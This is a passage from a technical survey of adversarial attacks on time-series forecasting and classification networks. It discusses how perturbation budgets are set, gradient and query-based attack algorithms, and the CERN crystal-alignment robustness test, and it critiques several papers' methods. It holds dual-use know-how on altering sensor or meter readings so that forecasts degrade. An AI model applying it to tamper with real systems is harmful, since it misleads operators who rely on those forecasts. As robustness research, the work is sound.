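The white-box attack took 300 steps of 0.05, which can move a reading by at most 15. One of the datasets counts births in the United States, which run to about 10,000 a day, so a change of 15 would be trivial. Yet on that dataset the attack increased the error of TimesFM, one of the forecasting models, by about 30 times its clean value. Unless the code also scaled the step size, the attack probably ran on data that was already normalised in some way. If so, the variance of a typical window would be close to 1, and the variance, the standard deviation and plain ε would give similar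 budgets. They would still differ for unusual windows. A window with half the typical standard deviation would get a quarter of the typical budget under the variance and half under the standard deviation.

Even under the most favourable interpretation, these budgets are large. Zhang and colleagues average their main results over ε from 0.25 to 1. If the unit is one standard deviation, ε = 1 would let an attacker change every temperature in the example by 5 °C, turning the freezing reading into a mild one. That is hard to reconcile with the "minimal perturbations" in the original abstract.

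### Basing ε on a measurement

A budget is easier to defend if it is based on a measurable quantity. Sensor noise is one candidate, because an attacker who stays within it produces readings that the sensor might have produced anyway. To set the budget, the researcher records the sensor's output under steady conditions, computes the standard deviation of the fluctuations and multiplies it by a chosen factor.

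If the noise is Gaussian, a factor of three standard deviations would still leave out one or two readings in a window of 630. Covering all of them with 95% probability takes a factor of about 3.9. The method also assumes that the noise during the recording resembles the noise in service, and that an attacker has to match only the size of the noise, not its pattern.

A calibration tolerance is usually larger than the noise and describes a different sort of error. A thermometer with a guaranteed accuracy of 0.5 °C might read 0.4 °C too high all year while fluctuating by only 0.05 °C from hour to hour. An attacker who adds a steady 0.4 °C imitates an error the guarantee permits. A zigzag of the same size also stays within the tolerance, but it fluctuates far more than the thermometer normally does. A threat model that takes its budget from the tolerance should therefore also limit how quickly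 the error can change.

The budget can also come from the threshold of an automatic check. Suppose a check raises an alarm when a reading is more than 1 °C from its predicted value, and the true reading is already 0.7 °C above the prediction. The attacker can raise the reading by only 0.3 °C but can lower it by 1.7 °C, so no symmetric budget fits both limits. The budget also changes whenever the operator adjusts the threshold to reduce false alarms. This approach assumes that the attacker knows the check and that nobody else is watching the data.

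*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) uses two kinds of limit. To design a robust forecaster, it assumes an attacker limited by a detector. To find which parts of the network amplify a perturbation most, it uses perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 1. This bound serves to compare the parts under the same disturbance and doesn't describe any real attacker.

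Engineers may also know of faults that a norm describes badly. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) studies a classifier of spin-rate and friction signals, using perturbations chosen after discussions with domain experts. The meaning of ε depends on the type of perturbation. It is a fraction of the signal's amplitude for random noise, the slope of a steady drift for a degrading sensor, and the share of data points lost for a communication fault. A drift of 0.01 per reading reaches 1 after 100 readings and 6.3 after 630, so the same ε gives a much larger perturbation in a long series.

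Even for random noise, whether ε is a hard limit depends on the distribution. The paper describes ε = 0.01 as noise of up to 1% of the amplitude. This is true of its uniform noise, which ranges from −1 to 1 before scaling. Its Gaussian noise has a variance of 1 before scaling, so about a third of the values would exceed 1% in magnitude.

The next table lists budgets from recent papers. The last column shows how far each budget would let an attacker move the 14 °C reading if the scale were computed from the four temperatures.

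| Source | Year | ε | Unit | Change to the 14 °C reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 0.25 to 1 | Variance of the input, according to the text | 6.25 to 25 °C |
| *Fre-CW* | 2025 | 0.25 | Normalised series, taken here as standard deviations | 1.25 °C |
| Su and colleagues | 2026 | 0.1 | The reading itself | 1.4 °C |
| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | 2026 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | Range of an initial buffer | 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 °C |
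| Fink and colleagues | 2026 | 0.10 shared plus 0.02 separate | Standard deviation of each channel in the window | 0.6 °C |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* | 2026 | 1 | L2 norm of the whole input | 1 °C, if nothing else changes |

### The CERN study

Of these budgets, the one Fink and colleagues set for their crystal-alignment network at CERN has the clearest basis in measurement. As a crystal rotates, one of two radiation monitors takes readings near it and the other at an absorber downstream. At the correct angle, the crystal channels stray particles into the absorber, so the signal near the crystal usually falls and the signal at the absorber shows a sharp peak. The network labels each window as "channeling", "no channeling" or "partial well", a weaker effect that occurs at the wrong angle. A false "channeling" label could make operators stop at a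 poor angle, and a failure to detect channeling could force them to repeat the scan.

The study is about noise and not about sabotage. The attack algorithm searches for the worst noise that the equipment could plausibly produce. Fink and colleagues model the change to channel c at time t as

δ_{t,c} = σ_c · (0.10·u_t + 0.02·w_{t,c}), with every u and w between −1 and 1.

Here σ_c is the standard deviation of channel c in the original window, u_t is the shared beam component, and w_{t,c} is each monitor's own electronic noise. No reading can move by more than 0.12 of its channel's standard deviation. Each channel has its own budget because a single absolute limit would have a much larger effect on the channel that varies less.

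Fink and colleagues chose 0.10 and 0.02 after analysing the baseline noise in normal recordings, and describe them as a conservative upper bound on plausible fluctuations. But scaling by σ_c weakens the link to that noise, because a window that contains a channeling peak has a large standard deviation and so a large budget. Beam fluctuations may well grow with the signal, but there is less reason to expect electronic noise to do so.

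#### Inputs that no signal can produce

The software z-normalises each channel of a window by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then adds zeros at the start of any window shorter than 630 readings and passes the result to the network. Standard robustness software attacks the network's input, so the simplest test would search an L-infinity ball around the normalised and padded window.

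Fink and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, this ball contains inputs that no real signal can produce. Normalisation gives every channel a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. If an attack slightly changes one normalised reading and leaves the rest alone, the mean is no longer 0. No signal could have produced that input, because normalisation would have set the mean back to 0.

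The four temperatures have normalised values of −1.4, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.2. Raising the last to 0.3 gives a mean of 0.025, but a normalised window must have a mean of zero. Normalising again gives roughly −1.417, −0.224, 1.367 and 0.273, so the intended change of 0.1 shrinks to 0.073 and the other three values move as well. Adding 0.1 to all four normalised values also stays within the ball and might change a network's output. In the real system, this would correspond to a thermometer that reads 0.5 °C too high, an error that normalisation would remove completely.

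The proof shows that the ball contains impossible inputs. They make up almost all of it, because the conditions on the mean and standard deviation leave only a thin surface of possible inputs. An attack might still find genuine failures on or near that surface, so experiments are needed to measure how much the impossible inputs affect a test.

#### The test on 296 windows

Fink and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on 296 test windows, using the software packages Foolbox and ART. Without an attack, the network labelled 93.9% of the windows correctly. For the realistic version, they placed the noise model, the normalisation and the padding in front of the network as an extra layer. The attack then altered the original signal, and the software normalised the altered signal as it would in operation.

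They measured robust accuracy, the share of windows for which the attack found no failure, in two ways. The attack software reported the first figure. For the second, they converted each supposed failure back into a signal and counted it as a failure only if the signal was admissible and still changed the full system's answer.

| Attack | Software | Reported robust accuracy | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
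| Realistic noise model and full preprocessing | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Realistic noise model and full preprocessing | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their original values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Padding open to attack | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Naive, with padding restored and window renormalised | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Naive, with no correction | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

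The uncorrected naive attack made the network look almost useless, since only about 28 of the 296 windows appeared to withstand it. Checking showed that about 227 did, so roughly 200 of the reported failures were artefacts of attacking the wrong object. Anyone who relied on the first figure might have abandoned a network that withstood the realistic attack on about 235 windows.

A flawed attack can also make a network look too robust. When the attack could alter the padding, ART reported 0.716, which was too low because many of the failures were impossible. Removing those failures raised the figure to 0.919, well above the 0.838 from the realistic attack. The flawed attack had searched among invalid changes and missed real failures that the realistic attack found. Checking the results afterwards removes the impossible failures but doesn't find the real ones that were missed.

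The corrected naive attack is harder to interpret. Robust accuracy after the check was 0.669, lower than the 0.794 under the realistic attack, so the naive attack found failures on more windows. The check may have been incomplete. Fink and colleagues describe it as covering the padding and the limits on each channel. If it didn't also enforce the split between shared and separate noise, the naive attack could create a gap of 0.24 standard deviations between the two monitors, while the realistic model allows at most 0.04. Alternatively, the realistic attack may have missed genuine failures, in which case the true robust accuracy is no higher than 0.669. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that an attack gives only an optimistic estimate of robust accuracy, and the gap between Foolbox and ART on the same task confirms that at least one of them missed some failures.

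#### Fine-tuning on attacked data

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples generated during training. They tested the original and fine-tuned versions at three budget sizes, keeping the shared component five times as large as the separate one.

| Shared and separate budgets | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
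| 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

Fine-tuning helped at every size, by 4.7 to 18.6 percentage points. The gain without an attack was about one window in 296, which shows no visible harm to ordinary accuracy but is weak evidence of an improvement.

The size of the budget affected robust accuracy more than fine-tuning did. Doubling the budget from the middle setting cut the original network's robust accuracy by 40 percentage points, while fine-tuning at the middle setting raised it by about 7. If the true noise were twice the estimate, the fine-tuned network's robust accuracy would be 0.578 instead of 0.862, and operators would have a much weaker case for relying on it without supervision.

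## The attack as a constrained optimisation problem

A norm and a budget define the *feasible set*, which contains every perturbation the threat model allows. To find out how much harm an attacker could do, a researcher has to find the most damaging perturbation in this set. For a linear forecaster, the dual-norm rule gives the answer immediately. Neural networks have no such rule, so researchers use search algorithms, which can miss the worst perturbation.

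### Three formulations

Let D(δ) be the damage from a perturbation δ, such as the error of the resulting forecast. Attacks balance damage against size in three ways:

- The fixed-budget form maximises D(δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- The minimum-norm form minimises ‖δ‖ subject to D(δ) ≥ γ, where γ is the damage the attacker wants.
- The weighted form minimises ‖δ‖ − c·D(δ), where the weight c sets how much extra size one unit of damage is worth.

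In the four-reading example, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 °C lets an attacker move the forecast by up to 0.9 °C. Moving it that much requires an L-infinity norm of at least 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, an L2 norm of at least 0.9/1.257 = 0.716, or an L1 norm of at least 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The change with the smallest L2 norm is (−0.057, 0.114, −0.171, 0.684), which is mostly in the latest reading.

The same link holds for any model. A larger budget ε only adds perturbations to the feasible set, so the greatest possible damage can't fall as ε rises, and the minimum norm is the smallest ε at which that damage reaches γ. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) use this link on image classifiers in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, repeating a fixed-budget attack and using binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

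In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out that once a researcher knows the minimum norm for each test input, they can calculate robust accuracy at every budget without running another attack. Suppose a classifier labels five heart traces correctly, and the smallest changes that fool it have norms of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.2 and 0.3. Its robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 0.04 and 40% at 0.1. The full curve of robust accuracy against budget is useful because Dong and colleagues found that which of two defences looks more robust can depend on the budget.

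Forecasting models have no class boundary to cross, so someone has to choose the error threshold γ. Su and colleagues define an attack with two thresholds, one for acceptable error on clean data and a higher one for unacceptable error under attack. A power company could set the higher threshold at the error that would force it to buy expensive electricity at short notice. Without such a reason to choose a particular γ, it is simpler to fix ε and report the resulting error, as Su and colleagues do in their experiments.

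The weighted form needs neither ε nor γ, but c is hard to choose. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, discuss the same problem in model training. Unlike a limit, which has the units of the quantity it limits, a weight has no meaning by itself and its effect is hard to predict. Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers uses the weighted form, and Pintor and colleagues had to allow it nine rounds of search for c, each with up to 250 iterations.

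For some budgets, no value of c works. Ramirez and colleagues show that a suitable weight exists when the problem is convex, but otherwise a weighted sum reaches only the points on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. The four-reading forecaster illustrates this if damage means the squared shift in the forecast. A perturbation with an L-infinity norm of s can do damage of up to (1.8s)² = 3.24s², so the attacker minimises s − 3.24cs². If s can't exceed 1 °C, the best choice is no attack when c is below about 0.31 and the full 1 °C when c is above that. No weight leads to s = 0.5, although the fixed-budget problem with ε = 0.5 has an obvious solution.

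Here the forecaster is linear, and the squaring alone makes the attacker's problem non-convex. A neural network adds further nonlinearity. If its output barely changes under small perturbations and then changes sharply under larger ones, a weighted attack will not produce perturbations at the budgets in between.

*Fre-CW* avoids part of this difficulty by combining the two forms. It minimises the perturbation's L2 norm plus the squared distance between the forecast and a target, and clips the result to the budget after each step. On one set of electricity transformer data, the average distance between the target and the forecasts of PatchTST, a transformer-based model, was 0.358 without an attack, 0.262 under PGD and 0.210 under the weighted attack without its additional frequency term. The weighted form may not explain the difference, because the two attacks also used different update rules.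 The weighted attack used the Adam optimiser, while the paper's formula for PGD multiplies the raw gradient by ε and omits the usual sign function.

### The loss and the unknown future

The usual damage measure in forecasting is the mean squared error over the H future steps, L = (1/H)·Σ(ŷₕ − yₕ)², where ŷ is the forecast and y is a reference curve. Zhang and colleagues describe both untargeted and targeted attacks as maximising σ·L(f(x + δ), y). In an untargeted attack, σ is +1 and the forecast moves away from the reference, while in a targeted attack σ is −1 and the forecast moves towards a reference curve the attacker wants.

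A targeted attack need not use its whole budget. If the target in the four-reading example is 22.0 °C, a zigzag of 0.444 °C reaches it exactly, while the full 0.5 °C overshoots to 22.1 °C.

Zhang and colleagues use the model's own clean forecast in place of the unknown future values in untargeted attacks. Su and colleagues instead put the true values into the loss, as does *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. Researchers can do this with old data, and it is a reasonable way to look for the worst case, but a real attacker could not do the same.

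*Fre-CW* also seems to rely on the true future, even though its attack is targeted. The target is a sequence y with each value increased by a tenth of its magnitude. If y were the clean forecast, the unattacked forecasts would usually be less than 0.1 from the target on standardised data. The paper reports average distances of 0.216 to 0.420 for PatchTST, so y is almost certainly the true future. Moving a forecast towards a target this close to the truth can make it more accurate, so closeness to the target is an odd measure of harm.

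When the clean forecast is the reference, the gradient of the squared error is zero at δ = 0, because it equals 2·(f(x + δ) − f(x)) times the gradient of the forecast. An attack that starts from the unaltered readings therefore has no direction to follow and needs a small random change to begin.

That random change can also decide the direction of the attack. In the four-reading example, it determines whether the forecast ends up at 22.1 °C or at 20.3 °C, and 20.3 °C is closer to the true 21.0 °C. Su and colleagues describe an attack on wind power forecasts that chooses the direction separately, using a trained classifier to predict whether to push each forecast up or down.

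### Gradient sign, iteration and random starts

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each reading, keeps only the signs, and multiplies them by the budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

A targeted attack steps in the opposite direction, to bring the forecast closer to the target. The method is exact for a linear forecaster, but for a nonlinear one the gradient signs may be wrong by the end of the step.

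Suppose changing two readings by a and b °C raises a forecast by 0.3a − 0.05b + ab. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 °C wants to raise the forecast as much as possible. The gradient is (0.3 + b, −0.05 + a), or (0.3, −0.05) before any change. The one-step attack follows the signs of these two values and picks a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which lowers the forecast by 0.075 °C.

The iterated version, often called the basic iterative method, takes smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one and clips the total to the budget:

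δᵏ⁺¹ = clip(δᵏ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

With α = 0.1, it corrects the mistake after one step:

| Step | a | b | Signs of the gradient | Rise in the forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +, − | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +, + | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | +, + | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +, + | 0.285 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +, + | 0.330 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +, + | 0.375 |

At step 6, the gradient update would take *a* to 0.6, so clipping returns it to 0.5. The final rise of 0.375 °C is the largest the budget allows.

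Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop but starts from a random point in the feasible set, although some papers use the name for the loop with any start. A random start can help an attack avoid a poor local maximum, but it can also lead the attack to one. In the example, both components of the gradient at (−0.4, −0.4) are negative, so an attack starting there moves to (−0.5, −0.5) and stays there, with a rise of only 0.125 °C. Careful researchers therefore run PGD from several starts and keep the best result.

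The attack should also take enough steps to add up to at least 2ε, because the perturbation to a reading may start at −ε and need to reach +ε. Zhang and colleagues' 300 steps of 0.05 add up to 15 times their largest main budget. Su and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, which add up to ε.

### Projections

The way an attack returns to the feasible set after each step depends on the norm. For the perturbation (−0.2, 0.4, −0.6, 1.1) used earlier, the results are:

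| Constraint | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity of 0.5 | Clip each entry | (−0.2, 0.4, −0.5, 0.5) |
| L2 of 1.0 | Rescale the whole perturbation | (−0.150, 0.301, −0.451, 0.827) |
| L1 of 2.0 | Shrink every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero | (−0.125, 0.325, −0.525, 1.025) |
| L0 of 2 | Keep the two largest entries | (0, 0, −0.6, 1.1) |
| L0 of 2 and L-infinity of 0.5 | Keep the two largest, then clip | (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) |

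Rescaling and shrinking apply only if the perturbation exceeds the budget. The order matters for the joint set because clipping first could leave several entries tied at 0.5, making it impossible to tell which had been largest.

Keeping the largest entries also works badly with sign steps. After one step from zero, every altered entry has the same size, so size doesn't indicate which readings matter. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their default setting by choosing the positions in advance. The projection then clips the entries at those positions and sets all others to zero.

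The altered readings may also have to stay within a physical range. If a meter can't report negative power, a reading of 0.02 kW with a budget of 0.05 kW can fall only to 0 but can rise to 0.07 kW. Pintor and colleagues apply the norm projection and then clip to the valid range. If the original reading is valid, clipping can't increase the change, so the result stays within the norm budget.

### Search without gradients

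A black-box attacker must search the same feasible set without the model's gradient. Dong and colleagues distinguish attackers who build perturbations on a substitute model, attackers who can query the target and see its scores, and attackers who see only the predicted class. If the target is a forecasting model, an attacker who queries it sees the numerical forecast instead of scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested two query methods. ZOO changes one reading at a time and estimates the gradient from the change in the loss. For a window of 128 readings, one full estimate takes 129 queries, so their 500-query limit would cover fewer than four. This may be why ZOO was the weakest of their attacks. SimBA picks a pattern of change, tries adding and subtracting it, and keeps whichever version increases the damage. Patterns based on wavelets, which are short waves at different positions and scales,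 worked better than changes to single readings.

An attack can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because the search may miss a harmful perturbation. TimeMoE, one of the forecasting models Zhang and colleagues tested, looked fairly robust under PGD, which raised its error on one electricity transformer dataset by an average of 20%. SimBA, which uses less knowledge of the model, raised it by 80%, and it increased the error more than PGD did on all eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's mechanism for routing inputs between sub-networks disrupts the gradient that PGD follows.

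Their targeted attacks show another sign that the search failed. Above a certain budget, a larger ε sometimes left the forecast further from the target. The best perturbation can't do worse under a larger budget, because the larger feasible set contains everything in the smaller one. The attack must therefore have missed a better perturbation.

Different attacks can also give very different estimates of the same model's robustness. For one handwritten-digit classifier in Pintor and colleagues' tests, the smallest L2 perturbations found by one attack had a median size of 2.97, while those found by another had a median of 0.79. A researcher who ran only the first attack would have overstated the model's robustness almost fourfold. Repeated failures by strong and varied attacks are evidence of robustness, but only a mathematical guarantee can rule out a missed perturbation.

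### One perturbation for each reading

The methods described so far treat each window as a separate input, so they can change the same reading differently in each window. Su and colleagues instead require each reading to change by the same amount in every window that contains it, and call such perturbations *temporally unified*.

For windows of 96 readings, let pₜ be the change to the reading at time t, and let Lᵢ be the loss for the window that starts at time i. The attacker wants to maximise the total loss over all windows:

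J(p) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(pᵢ, pᵢ₊₁, …, pᵢ₊₉₅)

Changing pₜ affects only the windows that contain time t. By the chain rule, the gradient of the total with respect to pₜ is therefore the sum of the gradients that those windows assign to that reading:

∂J/∂pₜ = Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂pₜ, for i from t − 95 to t

Each iteration of Su and colleagues' method cuts the altered series into windows, computes one gradient for each window and adds up the values that belong to the same time. It then moves each reading according to the sign of the sum and clips the change. Their main version also uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier iterations. One gradient per window supplies the values for all 96 readings, so each iteration takes about as much computation as an iteration of ordinary PGD. A simpler version that handled each time separately would take about 96 times as much computation as a one-step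 attack.

How much this constraint limits the attacker depends on the goal. In the four-reading forecaster, each reading has a weight of 1.2 at first, then −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 as it moves back through the window. An attacker who wants to raise every forecast would like to change the sign of each reading's perturbation every hour to match its weight, which would raise each forecast by 0.9 °C. With only one value allowed per reading, the attacker instead raises every reading by 0.5 °C. The weights sum to 1.0, so each forecast rises by only 0.5 °C. If the direction doesn't matter, the attacker can alternately raise and lower readings by 0.5 °C, which moves every forecast by the full 0.9 °C, up one hour and down the next.

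Su and colleagues tested the method on four neural forecasters that used 96-step windows to predict the next 96 steps. The budget was 10% of each reading. The table shows the average increase in squared error:

| Dataset | Adapted PGD | Adapted momentum attack | Summed gradients with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT (electricity transformers) | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity consumption | 5.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
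| Road traffic | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The high average for electricity consumption is due in large part to one model, iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%. The errors of the other three models rose by 15% to 24%.

The adapted attacks were weak baselines. Su and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each window, then used the value from one randomly chosen window at each time. In the four-reading example, this would turn an attempt to raise every forecast into noise, since two of the four windows need +0.5 °C and two need −0.5 °C. The experiments suggest a similar loss of effectiveness. On the traffic data, the one-step attack raised the TimesNet model's error by 85.9% when each window could have its own perturbation, and by 3.8% after random selection. The table therefore shows that coordination across windows matters, but not how the new method compares with other sensible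 ways of coordinating them.

PGD was also at a disadvantage because it starts from a random point and its steps add up to only ε. A reading that starts at −0.5ε can get no further than +0.5ε. If the gradient's signs stay the same, the average change at the end is 0.75ε, while the iterated attack that starts from zero reaches the full ε. On ETT, PGD raised the error by 4.6% and that iterated attack by 6.3%, a ratio of 0.73. The random start probably explains most of the gap. The new method may also have been weakened, if the code followed the printed update rule, which reverses the step for negative readings.

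Even so, the constraint itself makes a large difference. When Su and colleagues dropped it in the traffic test, all but one of the earlier attacks raised TimesNet's error by 60% to 105%, compared with 15.5% for the unified attack. A test that allows separate perturbations could greatly overstate the harm from a tampered meter.

Kumar, Sadasiyan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, consider an attacker who alters each reading once and another who can alter it again in every window. The second attacker can do everything the first can, so a guarantee against the second also covers the first.

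### Acting before the future arrives

The summed-gradient attack keeps the historical record consistent across overlapping windows, but it uses future data to choose its changes. The change to each reading depends on every window that contains that reading and on the true outcomes for those windows. With 96-step windows and 96-step forecasts, this requires data from up to 191 steps later, or almost eight days for hourly data. The test can show what a well-chosen set of changes would do, but an attacker at the meter would have to choose them without this later data.

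*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) defines a causal version of the problem for models that take streaming input. The attacker can see only past readings and alter only future ones. Waiting longer gives the attacker more information but leaves fewer readings to change. The proposed attack continually updates its estimate of the best perturbation for future readings, based on those seen so far.

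An attacker may also have to decide when to act. In *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the attacker must carry out k successful attacks among n inputs and can't return to an input that has passed. The paper treats this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The standard solution for a single post is to reject roughly the first 37% of candidates, then accept the next one who is better than all of those. An attacker can likewise watch the early inputs to learn what a good opportunity looks like.

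Computing time is a further limit. *ROOM* (2022) argues that iterative attacks are too slow for real-time systems and that the usual threat model assumes unlimited time. How much this matters depends on how often samples arrive. An attacker has an hour to run PGD between hourly meter readings, but a fraction of a millisecond between digital audio samples.

### Budgets for each step and for a whole episode

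A budget can apply to each time step separately or to a longer stretch, called an episode in research on software agents. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that act based on images. It limits the change in each image to ε in the L-infinity norm, but its goal is to reduce the agent's total reward over the episode. The attacker can't carry unused budget over from one image to another.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets one L2 budget B for the whole episode. An attacker who has used U has √(B² − U²) left. With a budget of 1.0, for example, using 0.6 leaves 0.8 rather than 0.4, because the L2 norm sums squares. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) considers an attacker who alters the agent's actions and chooses all the changes over a planning horizon together, under a shared budget.

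The two kinds of budget suit different goals. Over 100 hours, a limit of 0.1 °C per reading allows an overall L2 norm of up to 1.0, but an attacker can move each four-reading forecast by at most 0.18 °C. With an L2 budget of 1.0 for the whole period, the attacker can use it all on one forecast and move that forecast by 1.257 °C. An attacker who cares about a single electricity purchase would much prefer the L2 budget.

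Kumar and colleagues limit the average change over the entire stream, which gives the attacker even more freedom. An average of 0.1 °C over 1,000 hourly readings would allow one reading to change by 100 °C if the others stayed the same. A budget meant to keep every reading believable also needs a limit on each reading.

Their guarantee applies to a model that adds Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to its inputs. If performance runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with an average L2 budget of ε can reduce the model's average performance by at most w·erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where w is the window length and erf is the Gauss error function. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the stream, but it weakens quickly as the window grows. If ε is a tenth of σ, the bound is 0.40 for a window of 10 readings, and for more than 25 readings it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

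### INTARG

INTARG, a live-stream attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, uses 75% of a buffer of recent data to train a network that forecasts one step ahead, and the other 25% to calibrate a range around each forecast. As each reading arrives, INTARG compares the width of this range with recent widths. If the target attack rate is 10%, it attacks only when the width is in the top tenth, using the one-step method, its iterated form or a version with momentum.

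Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe a wide range as a sign that the model is confident, but they also give the usual interpretation, that the range widens when demand is volatile. The rule therefore selects the moments when the forecast is least certain. In their plotted example, many of these moments came during peak demand.

The main reported result for INTARG is an increase in error of up to 2.17 times on one household's data and 2.42 times on data from 25 houses. These increases are relative to an attack that doesn't select its moments, not to the clean error. They count only the attacked steps, and the results tables give no clean error for those steps. Forecasts at volatile moments would probably have larger errors even without an attack.

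The effect of the budget also suggests that the perturbations did not cause most of the error at INTARG's chosen moments. On the single household, tripling ε from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error under the one-step version of INTARG by only 17%, from 0.253 to 0.297, while the error under the unselective attack doubled, from 0.117 to 0.237. If the perturbations had caused most of INTARG's error, tripling their size should have increased it by much more. Choosing when to attack may still help an attacker, but measuring that benefit would require the clean and attacked errors at the same moments.

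## Imperceptibility in a plotted series

An attacker keeps the norm of the perturbation within ε so that nobody notices the change. When people view the data as a plot, this relies on two weak assumptions, that the norm reflects how noticeable a change is and that a limit suited to photographs also suits line plots.

### From photographs to lines

In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) altered one value in a photograph and one in a heart trace, each by 37.72%. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the altered reading is an obvious spike.

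A line plot shows a value as a height, where a photograph would use colour. If the 38% change is measured against the range of the data, it moves the altered reading by 3.8 cm on a plot 10 cm tall and shifts the line on either side. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares this to altering a whole row or column of an image.

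Wang, Du and colleagues call their comparison a toy case, and it exaggerates the difference. The heart trace has 96 readings, while a photograph at the network's usual input size has about 50,000 pixels, so changing one reading or pixel affects about 1% of the trace but only 0.002% of the image. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) give a fairer illustration in *ECGadv*, though it is still an example for readers to judge and not an experiment. They drew two sets of numbers between −1 and 1, which differed by 0.1 in a few places, both as curves and as grey strips. The differences stand out more in the curves.

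The visibility of a change also depends on the plot's scale, even though the norm of the change stays the same. On a 500-pixel-high plot of a household's load, a change of 0.05 kW moves the line by 2.5 pixels if the axis runs from 0 to 10 kW. If the axis covers a quiet night, from 0.2 to 0.4 kW, the same change moves the line by 125 pixels. The horizontal scale matters too. A 30-second heart recording in Chen and colleagues' data has 9,000 readings, so on a screen 1,500 pixels wide, six readings share each column. A rapid zigzag would then look like a slightly thicker line, but anyone who zoomed in on one second would see the separate teeth.

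The usual image attacks produce a pattern that is especially easy to see in a plotted line. They step by the sign of the gradient and clip the result, so many readings are shifted by exactly +ε or −ε, and the perturbation jumps between these two levels. Ismail Fawaz and several of his co-authors tested these attacks on time series and later acknowledged in *Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) that spikes and sawtooth patterns sometimes make the altered series easy to tell from the originals. These patterns are obvious in a smooth series, but a jagged one, such as a household's power use, could hide them.

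Pialla and colleagues also plotted one series under several attacks and judged by eye how visible the changes were. The attack with the smallest perturbation left a faint sawtooth. The only change they could not see came from an attack that produces smooth perturbations, and it had the largest L2 norm. They judged only one series and knew where to look, but the example is enough to show that a smaller norm does not guarantee a less visible change.

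### Few large changes or many small ones

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker should alter a few readings or many. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues argue for altering only a few. Their attack penalises the number of altered readings and limits each change to 0.3. They reason that genuine series fill only a small part of the space of possible series, and that a perturbation with a large L2 norm is likely to push a series outside it.

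On a set of hand gestures, Ding and colleagues found that the L2 norm had to stay below 0.08 to evade an automatic detector. Each gesture has 315 time steps and three channels, or 945 numbers. They infer that an attacker can change each number by less than 0.0001 on average when altering all of them, and by 0.005 when altering only one in fifty. But these figures are based on treating the L2 norm as a plain sum. The correct limits are 0.08/√945 = 0.0026 for all 945 numbers and about 0.018 for 19 of them, so concentrating the attack allows changes seven times as large, not fifty. If every reading had the same influence on the model, concentrating the attack would also cut its total effect to a seventh, so it helps only when a few readings matter far more than the rest.

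The detector caught 14.3% of these sparse attacks on average, compared with 91.8% for the most successful rival attack that had no access to the model's internals. When Ding and colleagues altered the same number of readings but chose them at random, the detector caught 49.8%, so detection depends on more than the number of changes. The experiment did not test whether people could see the changes.

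Gu and colleagues argue that a single altered reading can be "remarkably noticeable" in a time series. They base this on the comparison with a row of pixels, and the spike in *TSFool* supports their claim. Pialla and colleagues add that one reading must usually take an extreme value to change a classifier's prediction.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Ding and colleagues mean hidden from software and Gu and colleagues mean hidden from the eye. Both groups' attacks are also less extreme than their arguments suggest. Ding and colleagues allow up to 100 altered positions, far more than a lone spike. Gu and colleagues recommend "local" changes, but in their experiments the local segment covers half the series, and the other half is perturbed more weakly. Showing viewers sparse and spread-out attacks that did equal damage would settle the question, but neither group did this.

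### Measures proposed in place of a norm

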